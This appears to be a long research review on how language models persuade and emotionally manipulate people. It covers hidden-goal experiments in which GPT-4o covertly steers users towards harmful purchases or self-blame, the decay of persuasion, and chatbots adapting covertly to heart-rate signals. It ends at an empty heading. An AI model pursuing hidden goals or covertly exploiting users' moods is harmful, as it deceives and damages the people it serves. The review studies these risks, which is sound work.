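In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people talked to GPT-4o about either purchases or emotional problems. The purchases included a fitness tracker and a weight-loss medication, and the emotional problems included low self-esteem and criticism at work. Each scenario described an imaginary user and offered four options, one designed to be good for that user and three designed to be harmful. The harmful options included a product that probably didn't exist and, in response to criticism, self-blame. Participants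 rated the options, talked to the model for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

One version of the model was neutral and aimed to benefit the user. A second had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychological research. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Decision | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
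|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for financial decisions, including 35.8% for the neutral version, but the hidden goal had a large effect by either set of figures. The gap probably overstates how much harm a bad adviser does compared with no adviser, because the neutral version gave good advice. In financial decisions, the neutral version led people to switch to the best option in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for the version with only a hidden goal.

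Sabour and colleagues conclude that a model with a hidden goal can manipulate people without sophisticated tactics. The experiment is weaker evidence about fear and guilt in particular. The version without the list was still told to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities and to choose a strategy, so it could have come up with a guilt trip on its own. The version with the list rarely used guilt trips, which made up 5.1% of its replies about emotional problems and 2.4% of those about purchases. False urgency never made up more than 3%. This version tried to make people feel good much more often, in 46% of replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases.

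The list may even have made the manipulation easier to notice. Without being asked, 29% of participants who discussed purchases with the strategy version mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% for the version with only a hidden goal. The groups had about 40 people each, so the difference was around six people. Among those who discussed emotional problems, the figures were 10% and 8%.

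Because the groups were small, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the strategies. The decisions were hypothetical. The researchers excluded people with physical or mental health conditions to protect them, which was reasonable, but these people may be among those most affected by fear and guilt.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Some conversations had a harmful hidden goal, such as getting the user to put more money into risky investments. Others had a hidden goal that was good for the user, and the rest had none. In conversations with a hidden goal, the model received three randomly chosen tactics at each turn and could use one or none. One of the three was always emotional, such as fear, guilt, flattery or hope.

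The odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the hidden goal was harmful. The versions with harmful and beneficial goals had the same tactics available, so the goal must have determined which way the tactics pushed people. Fear of poverty in old age, for instance, could push someone towards a sensible savings plan or a reckless investment.

Shen and colleagues did not report which tactics worked, but they tested whether several existing methods for detecting manipulation in text could predict how far people's beliefs had moved. The only one that could was a general rating of how persuasive the model was, which had a correlation of 0.14 with the size of the change. A method that flagged any unethical persuasion strategy had a correlation of −0.02.

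This agrees with DeepMind's finding that more manipulative replies are not reliably more influential, and it has the same weakness, since the model again chose when to use each tactic. Tactics are also hard to identify, as two trained annotators agreed only 55% of the time on which one a reply contained. The size of the change in ratings is a rough measure of influence, because the average of about 16 points out of 100 includes changes in the wrong direction and the ordinary inconsistency of people who rate the same statement twice.

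### What models do without instructions to persuade

These experiments show what models can do when instructed to influence people. In ordinary use, models may rarely try to frighten or shame anyone. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while a language model played the user. They took the opening questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. The models had instructions to persuade in some conversations and only minimal guidance in the others.

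When language models were not told to persuade, all but three of their 7,657 replies still contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques. The 40 included logical appeals and encouragement, and a helpful answer will usually contain one or the other, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Logical appeals appeared in 69% of replies. Encouragement appeared in 20% of replies overall and in 53% of those about mental health, where it was the most common technique.

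The researchers also labelled popular human answers to the same Reddit posts. People appealed to negative emotion about 10 percentage points more often than the models did, and only people made threats. If models do learn emotional habits from human writing, they don't seem to copy the unpleasant ones in full. Qwen3, a Chinese model, appealed to positive emotions noticeably more than the average of the five models.

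Because the users were simulated, the audit cannot show whether any of these techniques influenced a real person. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models they were auditing, to label the techniques.

Akbulut and colleagues also simulated policy conversations. The model's cue rate was 1.9% when it was told only to help the user reach a decision, 22.3% when it had a covert goal, and 64.5% when it was explicitly told to use the tactics. So if a company gives its chatbot something to sell, the chatbot might use some fear and guilt even if the company didn't ask it to.

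Even so, the emotional techniques that models choose are often pleasant ones. Sabour and colleagues' model tended to make users feel good even when it had a list of harsher tactics available, and the models in the audit mostly encouraged distressed users. In everyday use, models may therefore be more likely to influence users emotionally through praise and comfort than through fear and guilt. No experiment described in this section measured how much more persuasive advice becomes when praise or comfort is added.

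### From political opinions to personal decisions

There is fairly good evidence that fear and guilt don't play a large role in changing political opinions. Extra manipulative tactics made little difference in the DeepMind policy studies, and an instruction to use facts worked better than the alternatives in the *Levers* experiments. Someone who wants a chatbot to change people's views on facial recognition would probably do better to ask it for evidence than for appeals to guilt. Emotion could still have contributed to persuasion in both cases, since neither study removed the emotion and kept the facts.

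The evidence on political behaviour is less consistent. In the later experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, stirring people's emotions was one of the better ways to get them to sign a petition. In the DeepMind studies, the manipulative tactics raised signatures only from 39% to 40%. The instructions may explain the difference, because a model told to stir emotions can use hope or sympathy, while DeepMind chose all its tactics for being manipulative.

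Researchers have done little to test how fear and guilt affect personal decisions. The significant effects in finance and health suggest that manipulative tactics may matter more in those areas, but the people in those studies were choosing between invented funds and supplements, with at most a few dollars at stake. Sabour and colleagues' participants imagined themselves as a fictional user, and Shen and colleagues measured agreement with general statements such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes". None of these people was deciding whether to leave a partner, refuse treatment or keep paying for a companion app. Guilt might influence such decisions more, since people feel it more strongly towards those they are close to. But people might also resist more, because reactance depends on how much the threatened freedom matters to them.

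The results also depend on the model, and every model in these studies dates from 2025 or earlier. In the *Levers* experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to a change in OpenAI's training, because the two versions were about the same size. A similar change could make a model better or worse at using fear and guilt, and users would have no way of knowing.

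## How long emotional persuasion lasts

Most of the experiments described so far measured people's reactions within minutes of a message or conversation. There are two opposed expectations about what happens later. One is that the effect fades along with the feeling. *Affect as a Decision System of the Present* (2012) offers a theoretical reason for this, arguing that the system people use to judge by feeling is "inherently anchored in the present". That would fit the indirect evidence that arousal affects on-the-spot choices more than settled opinions.

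The other expectation is that attitudes based on emotion last longer. Someone may still dislike a politician after forgetting every reason they had for it. When researchers asked more than 1,000 people whether attitudes based on emotion are more stable than attitudes based on rational analysis, only 15% expressed any belief that they are, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Opinions and Attitudes Can Last When They Are Based on Emotion*.

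### Choices made after the feeling has passed

In 1976, Alice Isen and colleagues gave people a free gift at their front door and later telephoned them to ask for help. The gift made people more willing to help, but the effect weakened over the next 20 minutes, presumably because the good mood faded. Andrade and Ariely, in *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, cite this as evidence that the effects of feelings are brief, then describe how an effect could outlast the feeling. People often don't notice that a passing mood has influenced a decision, so they may later treat the decision as a sign of what they value and act accordingly.

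Their experiment had four main steps:

1. Some students watched a film clip in which an employee smashes his firm's models after an arrogant boss fires him. Others watched an episode of the comedy *Friends*.
2. An anonymous partner then offered each of them $2.50 out of $10. If they refused, neither side got anything. Among the angry students 73% refused, compared with 40% of the happy ones.
3. Everyone spent about 20 minutes on a dull task with pictures. By the end, the two groups no longer differed detectably in anger or happiness.
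4. The students now divided $10 themselves, with a new partner who could refuse. Those who had been angry kept $5.80 on average, and those who had been happy kept $6.50.

Leftover anger is an unlikely explanation, since anger usually makes people less generous. Andrade and Ariely suggest that students who had refused an unfair offer concluded that they cared about fairness. The students might instead have expected their new partners to refuse a low offer, as they themselves had. To check this, the researchers had the students divide another $10 with a partner who could not refuse. The students who had been angry still kept less ($7.00 compared with $8.00), but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

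The evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from 51 students, and no group was in a neutral mood, so either clip could have produced the difference. Andrade and Ariely also report that the first decision predicted the later offer, while the film no longer did once they controlled for that decision. This does not show that the first decision caused the later offer, because people who care about fairness will both refuse low offers and make generous ones, whatever film they have seen. The decisions were also similar and took place in one session. Andrade and Ariely say it remains open whether such an effect would last in everyday life.

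Other experiments cover longer periods. In 1996, Victor Ottati and Linda Isbell put people in a good or bad mood and gave them information about a political candidate they knew they would have to evaluate. The mood still affected their judgements a week later. Pocheptsova and Novemsky (2010), in *When Do Incidental Mood Effects Last*, found that a mood affected later judgements of something only when people had been prompted to evaluate it while in that mood. In one of their studies, people saw a painting while in a particular mood. Five days later, the mood had no effect on the ratings of people who hadn't been asked to judge the painting when they saw it.

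A chatbot can easily provide such a prompt. If a user is angry after a quarrel with their sister, the chatbot might ask whether the sister has ever really supported them. The user's answer could outlast the anger. A poster or television advertisement can't ask a question and respond to the answer.

Getting someone to do something may be even more effective. In an experiment from *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, participants wrote an essay in favour of a proposal and became more favourable to it (d = 0.55). A week later, they were still more favourable than before the essay (d = 0.50). In a 1966 study, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser found that people who had signed a petition to keep California beautiful were more likely, two weeks later, to agree to display a large road-safety sign on their lawn. Neither study relied on strong emotion to get people to write or sign, but both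 suggest that if a chatbot used strong emotion to obtain a signature or a written promise, the act itself could maintain some of the effect.

### Attitudes founded on feeling

The main evidence that emotional attitudes last comes from Matthew Rocklage and Andrew Luttrell's *Attitudes Based on Feelings* (2021), which reports seven studies that followed more than 20,000 people. In one, people described recent Christmas gifts by choosing adjectives from a list, then did so again a month later. The more their first adjectives expressed feeling ("delightful") rather than practical judgement ("worthwhile"), the less their opinions had changed, particularly if those opinions were positive. Opinions of 40 brands showed the same pattern.

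The researchers also analysed 75,000 online reviews. According to Reynolds (2021), in *Opinions based on feelings are surprisingly stable*, they collected 12 years of Chicago restaurant reviews and kept those by people who had reviewed the same restaurant more than once. Reviewers whose first review was positive and emotional changed their star rating less the next time. Negative emotion did not predict stability, perhaps partly because most people who hate a restaurant never return, and those who do may have some reason to expect a better meal.

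These studies can't show that emotion makes opinions last, because people may write emotionally about things they already have settled opinions on. The final study was an experiment in which participants read about an invented sea creature, the "lemphur". Some read a touching story about a diver's encounter with one, and others read a factual text like an encyclopedia entry. Over the next few days, the story readers' opinions changed less.

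This is good evidence that an emotional message can have a longer-lasting effect than a dry one, but it does not isolate how long the effect of emotion itself lasts. The texts differed in content as well as feeling, and people may simply remember a story better than a list of facts. Readers of the story also had more extreme opinions to begin with, although Rocklage and Luttrell report that emotion predicted stability beyond other signs of a strong attitude. Participants had never heard of lemphurs, so they were unlikely to come across anything that contradicted what they had read. The emotion was also pleasant, so the findings are more relevant to a chatbot that makes a user fond of a product, or of the chatbot itself, than to one that uses fear or guilt.

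Better memory may help emotional messages last, although people can remember a claim without believing it. According to a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign summary, Hayden Noel and Hila Riemer ran three experiments with print and video advertisements. People remembered calm advertisements better at first and arousing ones better after a delay, but only when the level of arousal suited the claim. Pictures of frantic activity, for example, did not help people remember an advertisement about a relaxing holiday.

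The two expectations conflict less once we separate integral from incidental feelings. Isen's gift and Andrade and Ariely's film clips produced incidental feelings, which did not return when people thought about the decision later. The delight in a Christmas present is integral, and the present can evoke it again whenever its owner sees it. An incidental feeling probably has a lasting effect only if it leads to a judgement or an act, while an integral one can become part of the attitude. Few experiments have compared the two directly over weeks, so this is only a plausible reading of the evidence.

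### Fear appeals measured later

Tannenbaum and colleagues also grouped the samples in their review by the time between the fear appeal and the measurement. They separated messages that mentioned death from those that did not, because terror management theory predicts that reminders of death work better after a delay. The table gives the average effect (d), its 95% confidence interval and the number of samples.

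| Time of measurement | Message mentioned death | Message did not mention death |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.27), 70 samples | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.44), 124 samples |
| 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 (0.21 to 1.37), 5 samples | 0.02 (−0.29 to 0.33), 18 samples |
| More than 14 days later | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51), 14 samples | 0.46 (0.03 to 0.88), 13 samples |

Tannenbaum and colleagues treat the differences within each column of the table as no more than chance, because the intervals overlap. The table also makes little sense as a record of how a single message's effect changes over time. The effect of messages that mentioned death would rise steeply within two weeks and then fall by half, while the effect of the others would vanish and then return stronger than before.

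The later groups are too small and too varied to show whether the effects of fear appeals fade. The figure of 0.79 comes from only five samples. The figure of 0.02 comes from 18, including four from Wurtele and Maddux's exercise experiment with effects of 1.42, 1.22, 0.75 and −0.11, so some of the other 14 must have been negative. More studies like these would give a steadier average but still wouldn't measure persistence, because the rows come from different experiments with different messages and advice. Researchers who wait a month may also be more likely to measure behaviour, while those who measure on the same day can often measure only attitudes and intentions.

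The table does provide some evidence that fear appeals can keep working after people calm down. In the 27 samples measured after more than two weeks, both averages were above zero. Fear would rarely last that long, so something else must have kept the effect going, such as a decision people made while afraid or the information in the message.

### Can persuasion grow with time?

Persuasion usually fades, but under some conditions a message becomes more persuasive after a delay. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield named this the sleeper effect in 1949, after studying the US Army's *Why We Fight* films from the Second World War. Researchers later used the term mainly for cases where the message comes with a discounting cue, a reason to distrust it. For example, someone reads a convincing article against coal power and then learns that its author is unreliable. They dismiss the article at first,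 but weeks later they agree with it.

The original explanation, that people forget the source sooner than the content, was too simple, because most people in a 1951 experiment could still name the source. Hovland and his colleagues then proposed that people remember both but stop connecting them. For decades, the sleeper effect was hard to reproduce. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald looked for it in seven tests with 656 people and never found a real increase in the distrusted source's persuasiveness. They found only that trusted and distrusted sources came to have more similar effects over time, which can happen just because the trusted source loses its advantage.

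Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 17 experiments and concluded that the sleeper effect appears when three conditions hold:

- People note the important arguments as they read the message.
- The discounting cue comes after the message.
- People rate how trustworthy the source is immediately after the cue.

Pratkanis and colleagues explain this by proposing that the warning's effect fades faster than the argument's. Suppose an argument moves a reader 10 points towards a position and a warning about its author moves them 10 points back. Six weeks later, half of the argument's effect remains but only a fifth of the warning's, so the reader is 3 points closer to the position than before they read anything. When the warning comes first, people probably read the message more sceptically, so it has less initial effect that could outlast the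 warning's.

The sleeper effect is still fragile. Only five of the 29 tests in the 17 experiments showed a statistically significant increase in persuasion over time, although most of the 29 lacked at least one of the three conditions. The messages were about subjects such as coal, free school textbooks and consumer products, and the researchers did not vary how emotional they were, so it is unclear whether a feeling would last after a person learned that someone had induced it dishonestly.

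A user who learns after a conversation that the chatbot was working for a seller is in roughly the same position as a reader who is warned about a message only after reading it. The user may reject the advice that day but drift back towards it over the following weeks. If the pattern holds for conversations, it is safer to tell users about the seller beforehand.

### How much AI persuasion remains after a month

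Two large projects have measured how long persuasion lasts after political conversations with language models. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants one month after they had talked to GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained for the first conversation and 42% for the second.

Lin and colleagues' experiment on the 2024 US presidential election gave a similar result. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that conversations moved candidate preference by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that roughly a third of this remained a month later. In the peer-review file for the study's manuscript, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee puts the figure at about 34% after 41 days. The remaining effect, around one point, is small, but political advertising often has little effect even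 at first.

Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not detectably shrunk two months later. Persistence seems to depend on the subject, and perhaps on whether people hear the other side again afterwards, as voters constantly do during an election campaign.

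Each of these experiments measured how much of a whole conversation's effect remained, facts included, so none isolates emotion. Vargiu and Nai note that the models in Lin and colleagues' study used emotional appeals less than factual information, and that the emotional appeals were less persuasive. But Lin and colleagues instructed the models to be respectful and factual, and did not randomly assign the appeals.

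Researchers can learn little from the overall figure about how long emotional effects last. Suppose a conversation moves someone 8 points, 7 because of its facts and 1 because of the feelings it evoked, and 39% of the total, or about 3.1 points, remains after a month. The facts kept about 45% of their effect if the emotional point vanished within the hour, but only about 30% if it survived intact. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure the emotional effect separately, both immediately after the conversation and weeks later.

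### Repeated conversations

A persuader who can talk to someone every week does not need an effect that lasts. We can use the AI persistence figures to estimate roughly how repeated effects might build up, if we assume that the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day (exponential decay) and that each new conversation adds its full effect to what remains of the earlier ones.

The midpoint of Hackenburg and colleagues' two figures is 39% of the effect remaining after 30 days. If the effect decays exponentially, the share remaining after *t* days is 0.39^(*t*/30). About 80% then remains after seven days, and the half-life is 30 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.39, or about 22 days.

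Suppose a person has an equally persuasive conversation every week, and each conversation's effect shrinks to 0.803 of its size with each week that passes. If the initial effect of one conversation is called a dose, the total immediately after the second conversation is 1 + 0.803, or about 1.80 doses. After the third it is 1 + 0.803 + 0.803², or about 2.45 doses. Each conversation raises the total by less than the one before, and the total levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.803), or about 5.1 doses. An emotional element that adds one point per conversation could therefore add about five points for someone who comes back every week.

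This estimate is not a reliable forecast, because both assumptions may be wrong. Two measurements, one immediately and one after a month, cannot establish the shape of the decay. For example, the effect might drop to 39% within a day and then stay there permanently. In that case, ten weekly conversations would add up to 4.5 doses, the same as under exponential decay, but a year of them would add up to about 21 doses instead of 5.1. Lin and colleagues found that about 34% of the effect remained after 41 days, whereas the exponential curve would leave only 28%. This is weak evidence that decay slows down, because theirs was a different experiment on a different subject.

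The assumption that doses add up can't always hold. With daily conversations, the same formula levels off at about 32 doses. If each were worth 8 points, the total would be about 259 points on a 100-point scale. People can only move so far toward a position, and a persuader runs out of new facts and stories. If each conversation instead closes 10% of the remaining distance to the persuader's position, starting from zero, the effect of weekly conversations levels off at about 3.6 times that of the first. The total would be lower still if users grew tired of the appeals or resented them. It could be higher if each conversation made users more receptive to the next, but whether this happens with long-term use of companion apps is an open question.

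### When durability doesn't matter

How long persuasion lasts matters much more for opinions and habits than for a one-time act that is hard to undo. Someone who transfers money to a scammer and calms down twenty minutes later has still lost the money. The consequences of such an act can last for years, even though the feeling may be over in seconds. *The Long-Term Effects of Short-Term Emotions* (Ariely, 2010) gives the examples of buying a boat when happy and sending a nasty email to the boss when angry.

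How much a persuasive conversation affects a vote depends on how soon afterward the person votes. If the effect has a half-life of 22 days, a conversation six weeks before polling day would lose almost three-quarters of its effect by then, while one the evening before would lose almost none. Voting early by post can shorten the delay. Average persistence after a month is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a campaign that can choose when to contact people.

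Durability matters again when an act can be reversed. A customer with two weeks to return a purchase is better protected if the excitement fades within a day. But if Andrade and Ariely are right, the customer may conclude from the purchase that they must have wanted it. A waiting period before payment would avoid this problem, because the customer would have no earlier choice to justify.

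## Whether reading a user's mood adds influence

A persuader can tailor a message to fixed traits, such as age, party and personality, or to passing states, such as tiredness, loneliness or anger. An emotionally adaptive model responds to passing states, but most experiments on tailored persuasion have used fixed traits.

### Tailoring to fixed traits

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported an early positive result in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for particular personalities or moral outlooks, and tested the messages on 1,788 people. In the first studies, people compared an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts with one written for introverts. The more extraverted they were, the more they favoured the extravert version. Across the project, 30 of 33 effects were in the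 predicted direction and 20 were statistically significant.

These studies mostly measured how persuasive people found an advertisement, or what they said they would pay, so they do not show that anyone acted differently. Most of them compared a matched message with one written for a different type of person, so the difference could arise because the mismatched message put people off. Only the last study used a generic advertisement for comparison. Its 297 participants rated a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome 0.24 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale, and said they would pay $58 more for the trip. The same test with Nike sneakers found no significant difference. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also found a benefit from matching real political advertisements to people's openness to experience, but it too measured perceived persuasiveness.

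In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation increased the change in opinion by an average of only 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). They tried three methods: giving the model the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, training models on conversations that included this information and nine facts such as age and party, and using the same information to train a second model that picked the most persuasive reply. None of the methods added more than 1 point, while the simplest instruction to persuade moved opinion by 8.3 points without personalisation.

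Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion rather than ratings of a message, and their comparison was an ordinary conversation, which is already partly tailored because the chatbot responds to what the user says even without a profile. Once the user has explained why they oppose a policy, a profile may add little. The 0.43 points is therefore an estimate of what advance information adds, and adapting in general could add more. In the same experiments, conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage may come from responding to the person, although a conversation also lasts longer and leaves room for more facts.

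None of these studies tailored anything to a mood. In older experiments by DeSteno and colleagues, sad people responded better to arguments about saddening consequences, which suggests that matching a passing mood can aid persuasion. But those researchers had induced the mood themselves, so they knew what it was. A chatbot has to infer the mood, which is the first step of the loop described in the background section.

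### Inferring the state

Models are poor at naming the exact emotion a user feels. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations between 11 American adults and a chatbot. The adults marked where their feelings shifted, choosing from 20 words such as "nervous" and "jittery". Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to predict these labels. Ten of them scored between 0.133 and 0.141 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of the true labels it finds. A model gets no credit on this measure for "jittery" when the user chose "nervous", but even with partial credit for similar emotions, the best model scored only 0.278.

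Language models may be better at telling whether someone is upset than at identifying the exact emotion. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash labelled 705 messages by people seeking emotional support. Any two of the models chose the same emotion for 65% to 70% of the messages and agreed on whether it was positive or negative for 79% to 88%. Agreement does not prove accuracy, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. Models can also agree on the feeling a message expresses while its writer feels something else.

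*VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six AI systems identify emotion from voice. Speakers read the same script in different emotions, so that the words would not reveal the answer. The best system, Gemini 3.5 Flash, identified 44.3% of 280 clips correctly, compared with 14.3% for guessing among the seven options. The six systems recognised only 15% of the fearful clips and classed nearly half as neutral. When they did label a clip fearful, they were right 78% of the time, so they missed fear much more often than they wrongly reported it.

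The clips were acted and came without context, which makes the task harder than a real conversation in some ways and easier in others. People appear to be much better than models at such tasks. On a broader test of emotional skills in speech, *EmoS* (2026) reports an average of 84.8 out of 100 for people, about 54 for both GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 26 for guessing. Those two models are old by the standards of late 2026, and models newer than any in these tests may do better.

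*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that models are better at comparing two emotional states than at labeling a single utterance. A chatbot that knows how someone usually sounds might therefore notice a change that it would miss in a stranger. It is unknown how accurate the inference has to be to help a persuader, but a rough sense that someone is upset might be enough to choose a good moment for an offer.

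### Choosing the reply

The model then has to choose a reply that works on someone in that state. Lubrano and colleagues also had the models predict which of two replies a user would prefer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 64.6% compared with 50% for guessing, while five of the eleven models produced rankings that correlated slightly negatively with the users' own. Skill at naming emotions was only weakly related to skill at predicting preferences. A model might therefore choose suitable replies without identifying the emotion, although the reply a user likes best may not be the most persuasive.

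In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's tone changes what people do. They randomly assigned 360 people in the EU and the UK to chat for three minutes with one of eight versions of a GPT-4o agent that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Each version was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The researchers then asked participants how much of a virtual €10 they would donate.

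The pessimistic agents made people feel considerably worse, and people trusted them less and thought them less competent. But donations did not differ significantly among the eight versions, and emotional agents raised no more than rational ones. Pessimistic agents raised slightly more than optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations. Subtlety of tone probably doesn't explain these results, because 89% of the 193 people in a separate check correctly identified whether the agent was optimistic or pessimistic.

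Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic language can trigger bad feelings that make people comply. Their data do not fit this well, because people who felt better gave more. Each extra point of pleasant feeling went with another €0.52, and each extra point of arousal with another €0.29. These are correlations, so they do not show that a good mood causes giving. But if the pessimistic agents did raise more money, it may have been because of what they said, since their instructions were to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope.

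Each agent kept the same tone regardless of the donor's mood, so the averages could hide opposite effects on different donors, as in the earlier example of guilt and subscriptions. A gloomy tone might persuade people who arrived worried and put off those who arrived cheerful, but the experiment did not test this.

### Observing the reaction and adjusting

Models can persuade people without learning much about them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, used a game called MindGames to test whether a persuader can find out what someone thinks and plan around it. It works as follows:

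1. The persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development.
2. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target is missing four of them.
3. A target who learns two particular facts will prefer the persuader's proposal. One who learns everything will prefer a different proposal.
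4. The persuader therefore needs to know what the target knows and wants, and reveal only the right facts. In some games the persuader could see this information, and in others it was hidden.

The persuaders were either humans or OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. The table shows how often they succeeded, in percent.

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, visible | Humans, hidden | Humans, visible |
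|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that followed assigned preferences exactly | 6 | 65 | 29 | 22 |
| Person who role-played assigned preferences | 51 | 66 | 34 | 35 |
| Person with their own preferences | 43 | 94 | 37 | 54 |

When the information was hidden, o3 hardly ever persuaded the program, but it did at least as well as human persuaders when the target was a person. It asked people less than one question per game about what they knew or wanted, and gave them four or five facts, about twice as many as the human persuaders did. This fits the information view. People also made o3's task easier because they sometimes volunteered what they cared about, which the program never did.

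The bottom row suggests that information about a person could still help a great deal, but the evidence for this is weak. The 94% comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded about two-thirds of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit their stated preferences, and the gain was no longer significant when they relaxed this rule. Knowing the target also helps unusually much in MindGames, because revealing one fact too many can lose the game. The experiment also tested the effect of knowing a target's preferences, not their mood.

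Adapting to a user's reactions helps only if people differ in what persuades them. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half of the 84 people barely changed their opinions, while the rest moved a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. People therefore differ in how far they move, but a model would still have no reason to vary its appeal if the same one worked best on everyone. The early movement also suggests that a model may have little time to learn about a user within one conversation. It is unknown whether models can use a person's reactions to become more persuasive during a conversation.

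### A chatbot that adapted to bodily signals

The November 2026 experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole loop of reading a user's mood and using it to persuade them. A chatbot argued against participants' opinions while a headset tracked their heart rate and pupils. The 24 participants were aged 18 to 40 and came from a university. Each chose four statements on which they had a clear opinion, from a list covering subjects such as AI ethics and the cost of living, and discussed each one aloud with the chatbot for six to eight minutes.

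In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the instructions to adapt covertly and was told how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message; in the other two, it received neither. Participants had one conversation of each kind before the researchers told them about the sensing and one of each afterwards. They wore the same headset throughout, so nothing they could see showed which kind of conversation they were having.

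Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale with sensing than without it (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position about twice as often with sensing, and moved away from it in six conversations with sensing and six without.

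After the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points, a difference that could be due to chance. How far their opinions moved did not detectably change. They may have thought less of the chatbot without becoming any harder to persuade, but with 24 people the experiment could easily have missed a change. The disclosure also always came halfway through, so its effect cannot be separated from the effects of tiredness or practice. Tiredness is less likely, because ratings dropped suddenly at that point instead of declining gradually. Even after the disclosure, one participant "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with the signals.

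Wei and colleagues warn that these results do not show that the chatbot recognised emotions accurately, or that each adapted reply suited the person better. Heart rate and pupil size are ambiguous signals because both can change with mental effort as well as emotion. The chatbot also received the signals and the instructions together, so the instructions could have produced some of the effect. In an earlier check, four judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of comparisons when the model had both signals and instructions, 15% when it had only instructions, and 3% when it had only signals.

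The signals therefore changed what the chatbot wrote, but they need not have been informative. A model instructed to respond to heart-rate figures will probably respond to any figures. Wei and colleagues did not test the chatbot with random readings or another participant's readings, which might have worked just as well. The adaptive chatbot also wrote more firmly and asked fewer questions, which could have been more persuasive whatever the person was feeling. The topics also differed from one conversation to the next. The experiment is a good reason to study covert adaptation further, but it is weak evidence that reading someone's mood correctly adds influence.

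### Are distressed, lonely or young users easier to persuade?

Reading moods would be especially useful to a manipulator if some moods made people easier to persuade. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The fraud research described earlier suggests that excitement, frustration and stress may make people easier to exploit, while sad people read more carefully, which should protect them from weak arguments.

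*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites a 1992 review by Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood, which found that people with moderate self-esteem are easier to persuade than those with low or high self-esteem. One explanation is that people with low self-esteem take in less of a message, while those with high self-esteem are surer of their existing views. The unhappiest people may therefore not be the easiest to persuade, but low self-esteem is not the same as loneliness or distress, and most of the research in the review predates chatbots by decades.

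Susceptibility may also depend more on the moment than on the person. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance with a model's manipulative messages varied with framing, such as an appeal to authority or urgency, even on comparable tasks. It concludes that vulnerability is not necessarily fixed in a user. So a confident adult might be easy to influence on the night of a divorce, and a lonely teenager might be hard to influence about most things.

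The evidence about age is also unclear. Fear appeals had a larger average effect on university students, but the difference could be due to chance, and students differ from other people in more than age. There is better evidence that young people often talk to chatbots when in distress. Lubrano and colleagues cite a survey in which about 13% of American adolescents and young adults, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had used language models for mental health advice. Experiments that exclude vulnerable people, as Sabour and colleagues' did, cannot show how such users would respond.

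### The missing experiment

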